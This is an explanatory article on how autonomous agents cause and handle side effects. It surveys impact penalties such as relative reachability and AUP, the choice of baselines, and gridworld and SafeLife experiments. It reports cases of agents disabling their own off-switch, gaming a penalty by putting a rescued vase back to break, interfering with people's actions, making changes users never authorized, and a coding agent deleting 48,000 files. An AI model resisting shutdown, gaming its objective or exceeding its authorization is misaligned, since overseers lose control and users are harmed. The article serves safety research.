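# How autonomous agents should handle side effects and unresolved consequences

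## What side effects and unresolved consequences are

An autonomous agent is a robot or computer program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, without a person approving each step. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners and language-model programs that answer email, edit code or make payments. Such an agent nearly always changes more than its user asked it to. A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that is neither the task's goal nor a wanted result of reaching it, such as a scratched wall. An *unresolved consequence* is an effect of the agent's action that is still unfolding, unrepaired or unchecked when the agent moves on. For example, a payment that may or may not have gone through is an unresolved consequence, even if the user wanted the payment made.

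### A robot in a living room

Research on side effects mostly takes its vocabulary from the *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of choice over many steps. For example, a household robot might have to carry a box across a living room. The robot is the agent, and everything outside its direct control is its environment. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, which includes the positions of the robot, the box and the furniture. The robot picks an *action*, such as moving forward. Each possible new state follows with some probability, since the robot's wheels can slip. The robot then receives a *reward*, a single number, which in this example is 1 when the box arrives and 0 at every other step. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

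The last part of the model is the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The full model is the tuple (S, A, r, p, γ), which contains the states, actions, reward function, transition probabilities and discount factor. The best policy has the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward after the first step. If γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 0.37 times as much. Losses are discounted in the same way, so delayed damage weighs less in the robot's choice than immediate damage.

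In Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the state has to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future (the *Markov property*). If the robot left the front door open ten minutes ago, the state should include the open door. The chapter also describes tasks that run in episodes, like plays of a game. Each episode ends with a reset to a standard starting point, and the next one begins independently of how the last one ended. A robot that trains this way never has to deal with the mess it made in the previous episode, as it would in a real living room, which doesn't reset.

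### The vase and the omelette

Suppose a vase stands on the shortest route. The robot can take that route in 10 steps and break the vase, or take a 12-step detour and spare it. With γ at 0.99, the shortest route is worth 0.914 and the detour 0.895. The reward function contains no term for the vase, so a robot that maximizes its reward breaks the vase for a gain of less than 0.02.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds a second case, in which an agent must break some eggs to make an omelette. Breaking the vase and breaking the eggs are both irreversible, yet people would want the agent to spare the vase and break the eggs. An account based on irreversibility alone has trouble explaining this difference. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments, emphasizes side effects that are irreversible or hard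 to reverse. That seems right as a guide to which side effects matter most, but as a strict rule it would forbid making the omelette, however large the reward.

Whether a change is part of the goal is a better test for side effects than whether the agent could have avoided it. Avoidability does sort the vase and omelette examples correctly. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent can cross the room without breaking the vase by taking a little longer, but cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. Some side effects, however, are unavoidable. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians as it drives through puddles. If every road to the destination has puddles, the car cannot avoid the splashing, but wet pedestrians are still not part of the trip. Similarly,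 eggshells on the counter are a side effect of making an omelette even though no cook can avoid them, because the omelette consists only of the broken eggs.

Nor does a side effect have to be bad. Some writers therefore speak of *negative* side effects when they mean the unwelcome ones.

### Why nobody can list what to leave alone

A designer who foresees that the robot might break the vase can penalize it for doing so, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discussed this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives every other aspect a weight of zero, so an agent that optimizes it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. They suggest that the designer should have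 written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints", but nobody has written those constraints down.

Testing can also miss side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. The problem emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia.

In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues note a similarity to the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program to work out the results of its actions by logical deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses two formulas to illustrate the difficulty: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, a program can deduce from these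 formulas that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because nothing rules out that moving an object changes its colour. Someone has to add that moving doesn't affect colour and that painting doesn't affect position, and for M actions and N properties this requires almost M × N extra statements. Logicians now avoid most of that work by assuming that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary, a default called the common sense law of inertia. The technical problem is now more or less solved.

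Solving the frame problem has not solved the side-effects problem. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) calls side-effect avoidance a version of the frame problem, because each action can have many effects and penalizing every bad one separately is impractical. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) also compares the two, since both involve going through every aspect of the world that an action does not or should not change. The similarity lies in the length of that list. The frame problem is about predicting what an action *does not* change, while the side-effects problem is about what it *should not* change, which better prediction does not settle. A robot that predicts it will break a vase still breaks it if its reward has no term for vases.

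The nearest thing to a law of inertia for values is a presumption that Amodei and colleagues put forward themselves: the present state of the world may already reflect what people prefer, so a stray disturbance is more likely to do harm than good. This is weaker than its logical cousin (plenty of rooms are a mess), but it makes a general remedy conceivable. Knocking over furniture is bad in almost any task, so a remedy that works for a cleaning robot might carry over to a painting robot. They listed five:

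- Define a penalty for changing the environment, now usually called an impact penalty. A crude version that measures distance from the starting state would make the robot resist every change, including those that other people make.
- Let the system learn such a penalty over many tasks, separately from the tasks themselves.
- Penalize influence, so that the robot stays out of positions from which it could easily do damage. It would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even with no plan to use the water. The best-known measure of influence, *empowerment*, captures how precisely an agent can control its future, and it misfires: a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as one bit. An agent with this penalty might also destroy a vase to be rid of the option of breaking it later.
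- Have the agent take account of the interests of everyone its actions touch, on the grounds that a side effect matters because it harms somebody.
- Leave the agent uncertain about its reward function, with a prior belief that random changes are more likely bad than good.

Amodei and colleagues offered these five approaches as starting points, not as a replacement for testing. All five change the agent's objective or its beliefs about that objective. Once a vase is broken, the agent will return to deal with it only if its objective happens to give it a reason to.

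### Four things that are easy to confuse

When a software agent leaves something wrong behind, the trouble can be of several kinds, and they call for different treatment.

A *failure of the task* means that the agent did not reach the goal, as when an agent filling in a weekly plan writes the wrong venue into Thursday's square. Researchers have worked on such failures for half a century. The position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* cites work from 1972 on execution monitoring, a family of techniques for cases in which a plan does not achieve its goal in the real world. The paper treats the side effects of underspecified goals as another, less studied risk. Comparing the result with the goal can reveal the wrong venue, but not damage to something the goal leaves out.

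An agent causes a *side effect* if, for example, a user asks it to reply to a customer's email about an outage and it also posts a comment on the company's internal ticket about that outage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models, of the GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generation, on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The agents reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, but in 12.8% of those successful runs they also made a change the user had not authorized, which a check of the goal alone would miss. The 12.8% figure includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent should ask a question but the scoring treats the goal as reached whatever it does. On the other 156 tasks, the share is 4.1%. The benchmark counts unauthorized changes whether or not they cause harm, and a needless comment on a ticket may hurt nobody.

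Real cases can be far worse. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to mishandled junctions, which are Windows links that make one folder lead into another.

A *delayed effect* appears only some time after the action that caused it. For example, an agent that needs to free disk space might shorten how long a server keeps its logs from ninety days to seven. If it checked the server at five o'clock that afternoon, it would find every log in place. At midnight, the clean-up job would run and delete about twelve weeks of records.

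Whether an effect is an *unresolved consequence* depends on what the agent has done about it before moving on to something else. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection drops before any reply arrives. The agent cannot tell whether the money has left the account. If it sends the payment again, it may pay twice; if it reports success, the report may be false; if it does nothing, the supplier may never get the money. *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for assuring that an agent's physical actions have taken effect, shows more generally that when two different histories look the same to a controller, it cannot guarantee all three of truthful completion reports, no duplicate effects and eventual success in both. Under this design, the agent must settle the uncertain outcome before taking steps that depend on it, and a new attempt with different settings does not remove the uncertainty about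 the old one.

These categories overlap. The shortened log period is a delayed side effect, and also an unresolved consequence if the agent has moved on by midnight. The payment is not a side effect, because the user asked for it, so a penalty on side effects would not apply to it. A failed task can also leave an unresolved consequence. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,350 runs of agents on a benchmark of plan-filling tasks. The agents declared 1,074 of these done, but 393 of those still had a wrong value in place, which the agent's own receipt had confirmed as set. The receipts correctly showed that the agent had written the value, but not whether the value was right. The researchers do not offer this result as an estimate of how often the problem happens in ordinary use.

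Consequences that stay open also have a formal treatment in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026), which uses a logical language for actions and change. In its running example, an agent that unlocks a door acquires an obligation to get the door locked, and the obligation persists through the agent's later actions until something explicitly ends it. The paper extends to obligations a standard solution to the frame problem, in which a fact holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it held before and the action did not make it false. An agent that unlocks the door and then walks off to notify the manager therefore still has an obligation to get it locked.

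However, somebody must declare beforehand which actions create which obligations, which brings back the long list. This relates to a wider version of the frame problem that philosophers have not solved. A robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard has to update its belief about where the cup is, and also about where the spoon is if one was resting in the cup. It is unclear how the robot could ever establish that it had revised every belief its action affected. The philosopher Jerry Fodor likened this to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. An agent that tries to work out whether it has dealt with everything it left behind faces much the same problem.

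### Whether good planning is enough

An agent that plans under uncertainty weighs the possible outcomes of each action by their probability and takes the action with the best expected return. In principle, this may be enough to handle the consequences it leaves behind, provided its state, model and reward capture them. Suppose the agent has left a door unlocked. If its state includes the unlocked door, its model connects unlocked doors with burglary, and its reward counts burglary as a loss, then the best policy is to go back and lock the door whenever the risk outweighs the trouble. But any of these conditions can fail, and an agent that misjudges the state of the world may have no evidence except the records of its own actions, so it may need something more than good planning.

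Proposals to add a "separate component" can mean different things. The component may be a memory that lists the effects the agent has caused and not yet settled. It may be an extra term in the objective that lowers the agent's reward for what it disturbs or leaves unresolved. Or it may be an observer, a process with its own evidence about the world that can contradict the agent's account and stop the agent.

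## How impact penalties measure side effects

An extra term in the objective can cover side effects that no designer listed, as long as it responds to change in general and not to vases in particular. With an impact penalty, the reward at each step becomes

task reward − λ · d(s; s′)

Here s is the actual state of the world, and s′ is the *baseline*, the state the designer compares it with. The *deviation measure* d gives the difference between the two as a number, and λ sets the penalty per unit of deviation.

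In the living room, the route through the vase was worth 0.914 and the detour 0.895. A single penalty of 0.05 for breaking the vase lowers the short route's value below 0.87, so the robot takes the detour. With the same penalty for each of three eggs, an omelette with a reward of 1 would still be well worth making. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a penalty can spare the vase and allow the omelette in this way without anyone telling the agent which objects matter. They also pointed out that a designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and that a bad choice of either creates its own bad incentives.

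### What to compare the world with

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent with this baseline also resists changes made by people. Preventing changes the agent did not cause, only to keep its penalty low, is called *interference*.

Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small test world. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's moves, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state, so an agent minimizing its penalty knocks the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it.

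The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. To define "doing nothing", most researchers assume a special action, the *no-op*, that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had earlier proposed a stricter baseline in *Low impact artificial intelligences* (2017), a world where nobody ever turned the AI on. The two baselines can differ because people may react to a machine even if it does nothing.

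*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized for each action once, and its penalty doesn't grow when other people adapt to what it has already done. This baseline removes an incentive to undo finished work, which the inaction baseline can create, but it needs forecasts to detect delayed effects.

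### Measuring deviation by lost options

Most proposed impact penalties measure what the agent could still bring about after it acts. Comparing two states object by object is a poor way to measure impact because it doesn't distinguish a box that the agent has slid along the floor from one that it has wedged permanently into a corner.

They start from *reachability*. R(x; y) is the expected value of γᵣ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y by the best available policy, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γᵣ is exactly 1, R(x; y) is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from x to y. The simplest deviation measure, *unreachability*, is

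d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

An unreachability penalty is 0 if the agent is at the baseline state and 1 if it can never get back there. Because 1 is the maximum, an agent whose baseline is the room's starting state can break one vase and then ninety-nine more without increasing its penalty.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed as a remedy, is the average loss of reachability over all states x:

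d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. Take a room with two vases, let γᵣ be 1, and let the baseline be the untouched room. The room has four possible states: both vases intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. From the untouched room the agent can reach all four. After it breaks the left vase it can reach two, namely the present state and the one with both broken, so it has lost two states out of four and the deviation is 1/2. If it breaks both vases it has lost three out of four, and the deviation is 3/4. Unreachability is 1 in both cases.

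If there are a hundred vases, each one the agent breaks halves the number of states it can still reach, so relative reachability gives a deviation of 1 − 1/2^k for k broken vases. That is 0.5 for one vase, 0.999 for ten and just under 1 for a hundred. Breaking all hundred therefore scores only about twice as high as breaking one, and once the agent has broken ten, breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001. This happens because the measure gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, which could correct this.

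*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the method of *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its task, and the agent pays for any change in how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total of auxiliary reward i that the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then maximizing that reward, and ∅ is the no-op. The division makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards. If each of a hundred vases had its own equally large auxiliary reward, the penalty for breaking all of them would be a hundred times the penalty for breaking one.

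AUP assumes that the correct reward function, which nobody has written down, probably depends on many of the same things as other reward functions. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean factory floor, including goals nobody thought of. If this assumption holds, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue randomly chosen goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the correct one too.

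Because the formula takes an absolute value, it penalizes the agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind. If someone is about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch leaves the agent better able to pursue nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. However, the formula also penalizes useful improvements.

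### Future tasks and a proof about interference

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues argued that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. They replaced the penalty with a bonus for being able to complete a future task. If F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach that task's goal from state s, the bonus is proportional to

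Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" gives an agent a bonus for staying able to complete possible future tasks. Each task is to reach a goal state, and every possible state is equally likely to be the goal. An agent that breaks a vase loses the part of the bonus that comes from tasks involving the vase.

By itself, this bonus rewards interference again. Suppose the sushi world has only two states, with the sushi uneaten (state 0) or eaten (state 1). An agent that keeps the sushi from the person can still reach both states, while an agent that lets the person eat it ends up in state 1 permanently. Krakovna and colleagues calculate that, in a two-state world of this kind, staying in state 0 earns more whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1). With γ at 0.99, the agent will let the person eat the sushi only if future tasks call for eaten sushi at least a hundred times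 as often as uneaten sushi.

Their solution is to filter out future tasks that would have been impossible anyway. The method simulates a reference agent that has followed a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing, since the start. The real agent earns the bonus for a task only when both agents have reached the goal, so the factor for task i becomes

E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

where s′ is the reference agent's state. In the reference world the person has eaten the sushi. The reference agent can never reach a goal that needs it, Nᵢ(s′) is infinite, and the factor is 0 whatever the real agent does. Saving the sushi now gains the agent nothing.

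Krakovna and colleagues prove a formal version of this. They say an *interference incentive* exists if, with the task reward removed, some policy earns a larger total bonus than the baseline policy. Their Proposition 2 states that this incentive does not exist in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one possible result. Because the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′) is at least Nᵢ(s′), and γ is less than 1, γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′)) is at most γ^Nᵢ(s′), which is what the agent would get by following the baseline policy. The inequality holds for every task and every time step, so it also holds for the total.

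The argument does not hold in worlds with random events. In an example from the same paper, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The formula treats the agent's world and the reference world as separate draws, so if the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent blocks the person's way, the probability rises to 0.9, so the agent scores higher on tasks that need the vase. Krakovna and colleagues would like to compare the agent with a reference world in which random events turn out the same way, so that the person is clumsy in both worlds or in neither. They say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

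### Experiments from gridworlds to SafeLife

The first experiments used *gridworlds*, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes with each combination of three baselines and three deviation measures, and scored it from 0 (the unwanted behaviour) to 1 (the wanted behaviour). In the sushi world, relative reachability and AUP scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it had no reason to touch the sushi.

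In another test world, a box is in the agent's way. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes it to the side. Unreachability scored 0 here with every baseline because the agent cannot exactly restore the earlier state after either push, so it receives the maximum penalty both times. Relative reachability and AUP scored close to 1.

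These scores somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of λ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score that counted the side effect. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. A designer who has not foreseen the side effect would not have a score that counts it, and probably would not have a perfect model either.

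Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, with 30 randomly drawn auxiliary rewards. AUP achieved the best outcome in all five, including one in which the agent could disable its own off-switch, while relative reachability did so in three. They attributed the gap to relative reachability's inaction baseline and the fact that it penalizes only losses, and expected it to pass all five with AUP's design choices. In the box world, AUP needed only five random auxiliary rewards to succeed, which supports the guess that an agent's ability to pursue one goal is correlated with its ability to pursue others.

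The future-task method also caused no interference and no side effects where Krakovna and colleagues could compute it exactly. On their largest map, with three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent using a neural network to approximate it caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without the future-task bonus.

SafeLife was a much harder test than the gridworlds, with billions of states instead of dozens. It is a suite of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, and small disturbances can spread chaotically. In 2020, Turner and colleagues gave agents tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green cells did not affect the reward, and the side-effect score measured how far they ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

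The experiment used a single auxiliary reward because learning thirty would have taken too much training. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue that reward, and 3.9 million learning its task under the AUP penalty while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

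| Task | Reward under AUP | Side effects under AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher than PPO | 27.8% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

Surprisingly, even a single reward with no designed meaning helped. An agent with a cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward on the two middle tasks, where little changes on its own. When new cells appeared at random, this agent usually wandered about and earned nothing, as expected from the objection to the starting-state baseline.

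The size of AUP's advantage is less certain than the table suggests. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used in training. In a separate series of runs on the easiest task, AUP with the same settings left just over half of PPO's side effects, not 27.8%, and results varied with the levels drawn. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worsened the results, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds, and the researchers could not explain why. The penalty also shapes only the agent's final behavior, so the agent can still do serious damage while it learns.

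In later theoretical work, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) recast the problem as a game in which the agent learns its real objective only after it has begun to act. Researchers have also tested language-model agents for side effects, as in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, but counting unauthorized changes after a run does not by itself give the agent a reason to avoid them.

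### When no value of λ works

How large should λ be? Suppose that doing a task carefully earns a reward of R, and that a careless shortcut earns g more. The task itself requires a deviation of N, and the shortcut adds a further D. If the agent pays for each deviation once, and doing nothing earns and costs nothing, then

- the careful way is worth R − λN;
- the careless way is worth R + g − λ(N + D).

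The agent prefers the careful way to the careless one if λ is above g/D, and prefers it to doing nothing if λ is below R/N. A useful λ therefore has to satisfy

g/D < λ < R/N

For the vase, g is a little under 0.02. If D is 1/2, any λ above about 0.04 is large enough, and λ has almost no upper limit because crossing a room requires hardly any lasting change. The main objections to impact penalties describe other cases, where the range of workable λ is narrow or empty.

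Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range of the penalty weight λ can be very small and hard to find safely (cited in Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*). In the gridworlds of *Conservative Agency*, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode and any chance of auxiliary reward, so it incurred the maximum penalty and was worth 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. In SafeLife, a final λ of 0.1 worked well and 0.5 made the agent more cautious, but at higher values it stopped moving altogether.

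Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its job. Krakovna and colleagues followed a similar rule in their future-task experiments, choosing the highest λ at which the agent could still complete the task. This is practical because the designer only has to watch the task and doesn't need to know what the side effect is. But Lindner and colleagues object that the range of λ in which the agent does its job without damage may be narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may skip it and go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. Adjusting λ in response to observed harm avoids guessing, but some harm has to occur first.

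**Penalties that ignore value.** Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant. Its reward is proportional to production, and its penalty is proportional to the mass of waste the plant releases. One reaction releases a lot of harmless oxygen and another releases a small amount of poison. The system picks the second because its waste has less mass. In terms of the window, D is negative because the harmful choice has the smaller measured deviation, so raising λ only makes that choice more attractive. At a high enough λ, the system shuts the plant down, which is safe but useless. This kind of penalty also discourages unexpected benefits. If the system found a way to capture carbon dioxide for free, the penalty would give it a reason not to do so.

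Mass is arguably a bad deviation measure, and a designer could choose a better one. Under AUP, for example, the designer could add an auxiliary reward for a river with live fish in it, so that releasing poison would incur a larger penalty than releasing oxygen. This works only if the designer thinks of the river, because auxiliary rewards drawn at random give no particular reason to penalize poison more than oxygen. Lindner and colleagues regard specifying these values as an open problem, and it is much the same problem that the penalty was meant to avoid. An impact penalty seems best understood as a presumption in favour of leaving things alone, which is sensible in a tidy living room but gives poor guidance for running a plant that has to release something.

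**Chaotic environments.** A robot that crosses a garden stirs the air, which changes the weather some weeks later. If the deviation measure registers such changes, nearly everything the agent does counts as a large impact. N grows, R/N shrinks, and the agent either stays put or has a λ so low that real damage goes unpenalized. Better prediction makes this worse because the agent foresees more of the changes.

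Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world in coarser terms. For instance, a program that forecasts demand for an online shop should not model each customer separately. Lindner and colleagues reply that even a coarse description would include the difference in the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggested comparing probabilities instead of individual histories. Rain on a given day next month is about as likely whether or not the robot crosses the garden, so by this standard the robot has not changed the weather. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no concrete method that used this idea.

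Comparing probabilities can miss harm the agent causes. If the clumsy visitor would have broken the vase one time in ten, an agent that stops the visitor but then breaks the vase itself just as often leaves the probabilities unchanged and receives no penalty. Matching chance events between the two worlds, as Krakovna and colleagues would like, would penalize this agent. But matching helps little in a chaotic world, where the agent's slightest movement can change much of what follows. A real house presents both problems, since it has both unpredictable weather and clumsy visitors. The SafeLife results are somewhat encouraging, because AUP reduced side effects there even though the cell patterns are chaotic. This may be because AUP compares what the agent can achieve rather than the cells themselves.

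**Unsafe inaction.** The no-op is harmless for a cleaning robot, but Krakovna and colleagues note that a car on a winding road would crash if the agent driving it did nothing at any moment. The crash in the baseline would also spill any coffee in the car, so D is 0 for an agent that spills coffee while driving, and raising λ can't discourage the spill. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't necessarily help, since an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

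An expert can write a better default for a particular job, such as following the road, but nobody has found a way to define a safe default for every task. For now, this restricts impact penalties to agents that can stop at any time without making things worse. Many software agents can probably do this most of the time, but not when they are halfway through moving a database.

### Doubts about very capable agents

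Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method would all be inadequate for agents far more capable than any in these experiments. Each method has to learn reachabilities or values by exploring. An agent that explores in the real world has no protection while it learns, and what it learns in a simulator may not hold outside it. The methods also assume that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, which is rarely possible in real environments. And they penalize all large effects, although people might one day want an AI system to do something drastic, such as protecting them from another AI system. Schimpf and Fluri support these objections with arguments rather than experiments, and they credit AUP with some mathematical guarantees.

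Other researchers doubted early on that the approach would matter much. Oliver Habryka supported a grant for Turner's work and endorsed the way Turner went about research, but he thought that research on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of AI alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*.

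Turner came to share much of this pessimism. He worried that if developers know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, low-impact agents keep the world safe only until somebody sets the penalty too low or leaves it out. He also worried that limiting any single system's impact may not help if the harm comes from a great many systems slowly pushing society off course. In 2022 he wrote that AUP was pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and that he should have stopped working on impact measures much sooner. He was still pleased that a single random goal could make an agent cautious in a complicated environment.

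An impact penalty can be useful without solving alignment. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* lists several such uses, including guarding against extreme behaviour when the designers have got the objective slightly wrong, adding a precaution while testing a system that may be dangerous, and limiting early AI systems built for narrow tasks. Turner's worry about other developers hardly applies to the last use, because a company that wants its cleaning robot to leave the vases alone has no reason to switch the penalty off.

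## Delayed effects and when an agent should undo them

An impact penalty affects what an agent does after finishing its task as well as how it does the task. The agent may cancel the effects of its own earlier actions, which researchers call *offsetting*. A robot that closes the door behind it is offsetting, and so is a robot that rescues a vase and then throws it away. It is hard to design a penalty that encourages the first behavior but not the second.

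### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a small test world to check for unwanted offsetting. A conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should take the vase off and then stay put.

The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so the agent is penalized for every step that the rescued vase stays whole. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step over the last 15 steps. An agent that leaves the vase alone after the rescue scores 50 − 15 = 35. An agent that puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break keeps nearly all of the 50, because it has already collected its reward for the rescue.

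In the experiment, the agent put the vase back, scoring 0, under both unreachability and relative reachability with this baseline when they discounted states that take longer to reach. It did the same under every penalty that counted gains as well as losses, because a whole vase gives the agent options that it lacks in the baseline world. It did not put the vase back under the undiscounted penalties that counted only losses. An agent with a whole vase can still break it, so rescuing the vase removes no options and creates no penalty for the agent to reduce.

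Turner and colleagues designed the stepwise inaction baseline for cases like this. The agent receives at most one penalty for lifting the vase off the belt, and putting the vase back does not reduce that penalty. With this baseline, the agent left the vase safely off the belt under every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the baseline for much the same reasons, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP, which relies on it.

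### The open door

A last-step comparison used on its own misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, skipping the agent's latest action would not have prevented the breakage, so the comparison doesn't count it as the agent's effect.

The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing from a given state onwards. The agent compares a forecast from the state its action leads to with one from the state that doing nothing would lead to. In the first forecast the falling vase breaks, and in the second it is still in the agent's hand. The agent receives a penalty for the difference as soon as it lets go.

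Turner and colleagues' off-switch test depends on such forecasts. In this gridworld, the agent is shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. Without a rollout, the agent compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then disabling it, which is almost as good for its auxiliary goals. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 1. Comparing it with being shut down would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the experiment's γ of 0.996. The version of AUP that learned without a model or rollouts failed this test, and the version that passed could plan nine steps ahead.

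A forecast that compares the two worlds at a single future step misses whatever happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare them at every future step k and give each comparison the weight (1 − γ)γ^k. A permanent effect that begins K steps from now then carries γ^K of its full penalty. With γ at 0.99, a vase that breaks two steps from now carries 98% of the full penalty, but one that breaks 500 steps from now carries less than 1%. The agent is therefore penalized very little for slow damage, even if it predicts the damage perfectly.

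In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues described a case where even a perfect, undiscounted rollout gives the wrong result. An agent has to leave the house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, wind will knock over a vase inside, so it should close the door behind it. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, and the agent is penalized. Once the agent is outside, however, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the broken vase is now part of the baseline and the agent receives no further penalty for walking away with the door open.

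Suppose the broken vase carries a penalty of 10, the effort of closing the door a penalty of 1, and the open door itself no penalty. The third row assumes that the agent is penalized once, for the state of the world at the end.

| Penalty | Cost of leaving the door open | Cost of closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Last-step baseline, losses only | 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| Last-step baseline, gains and losses | 10 | 10 + 1 + 10 = 21 |
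| Inaction baseline from the start, losses only | 10 | 1 |

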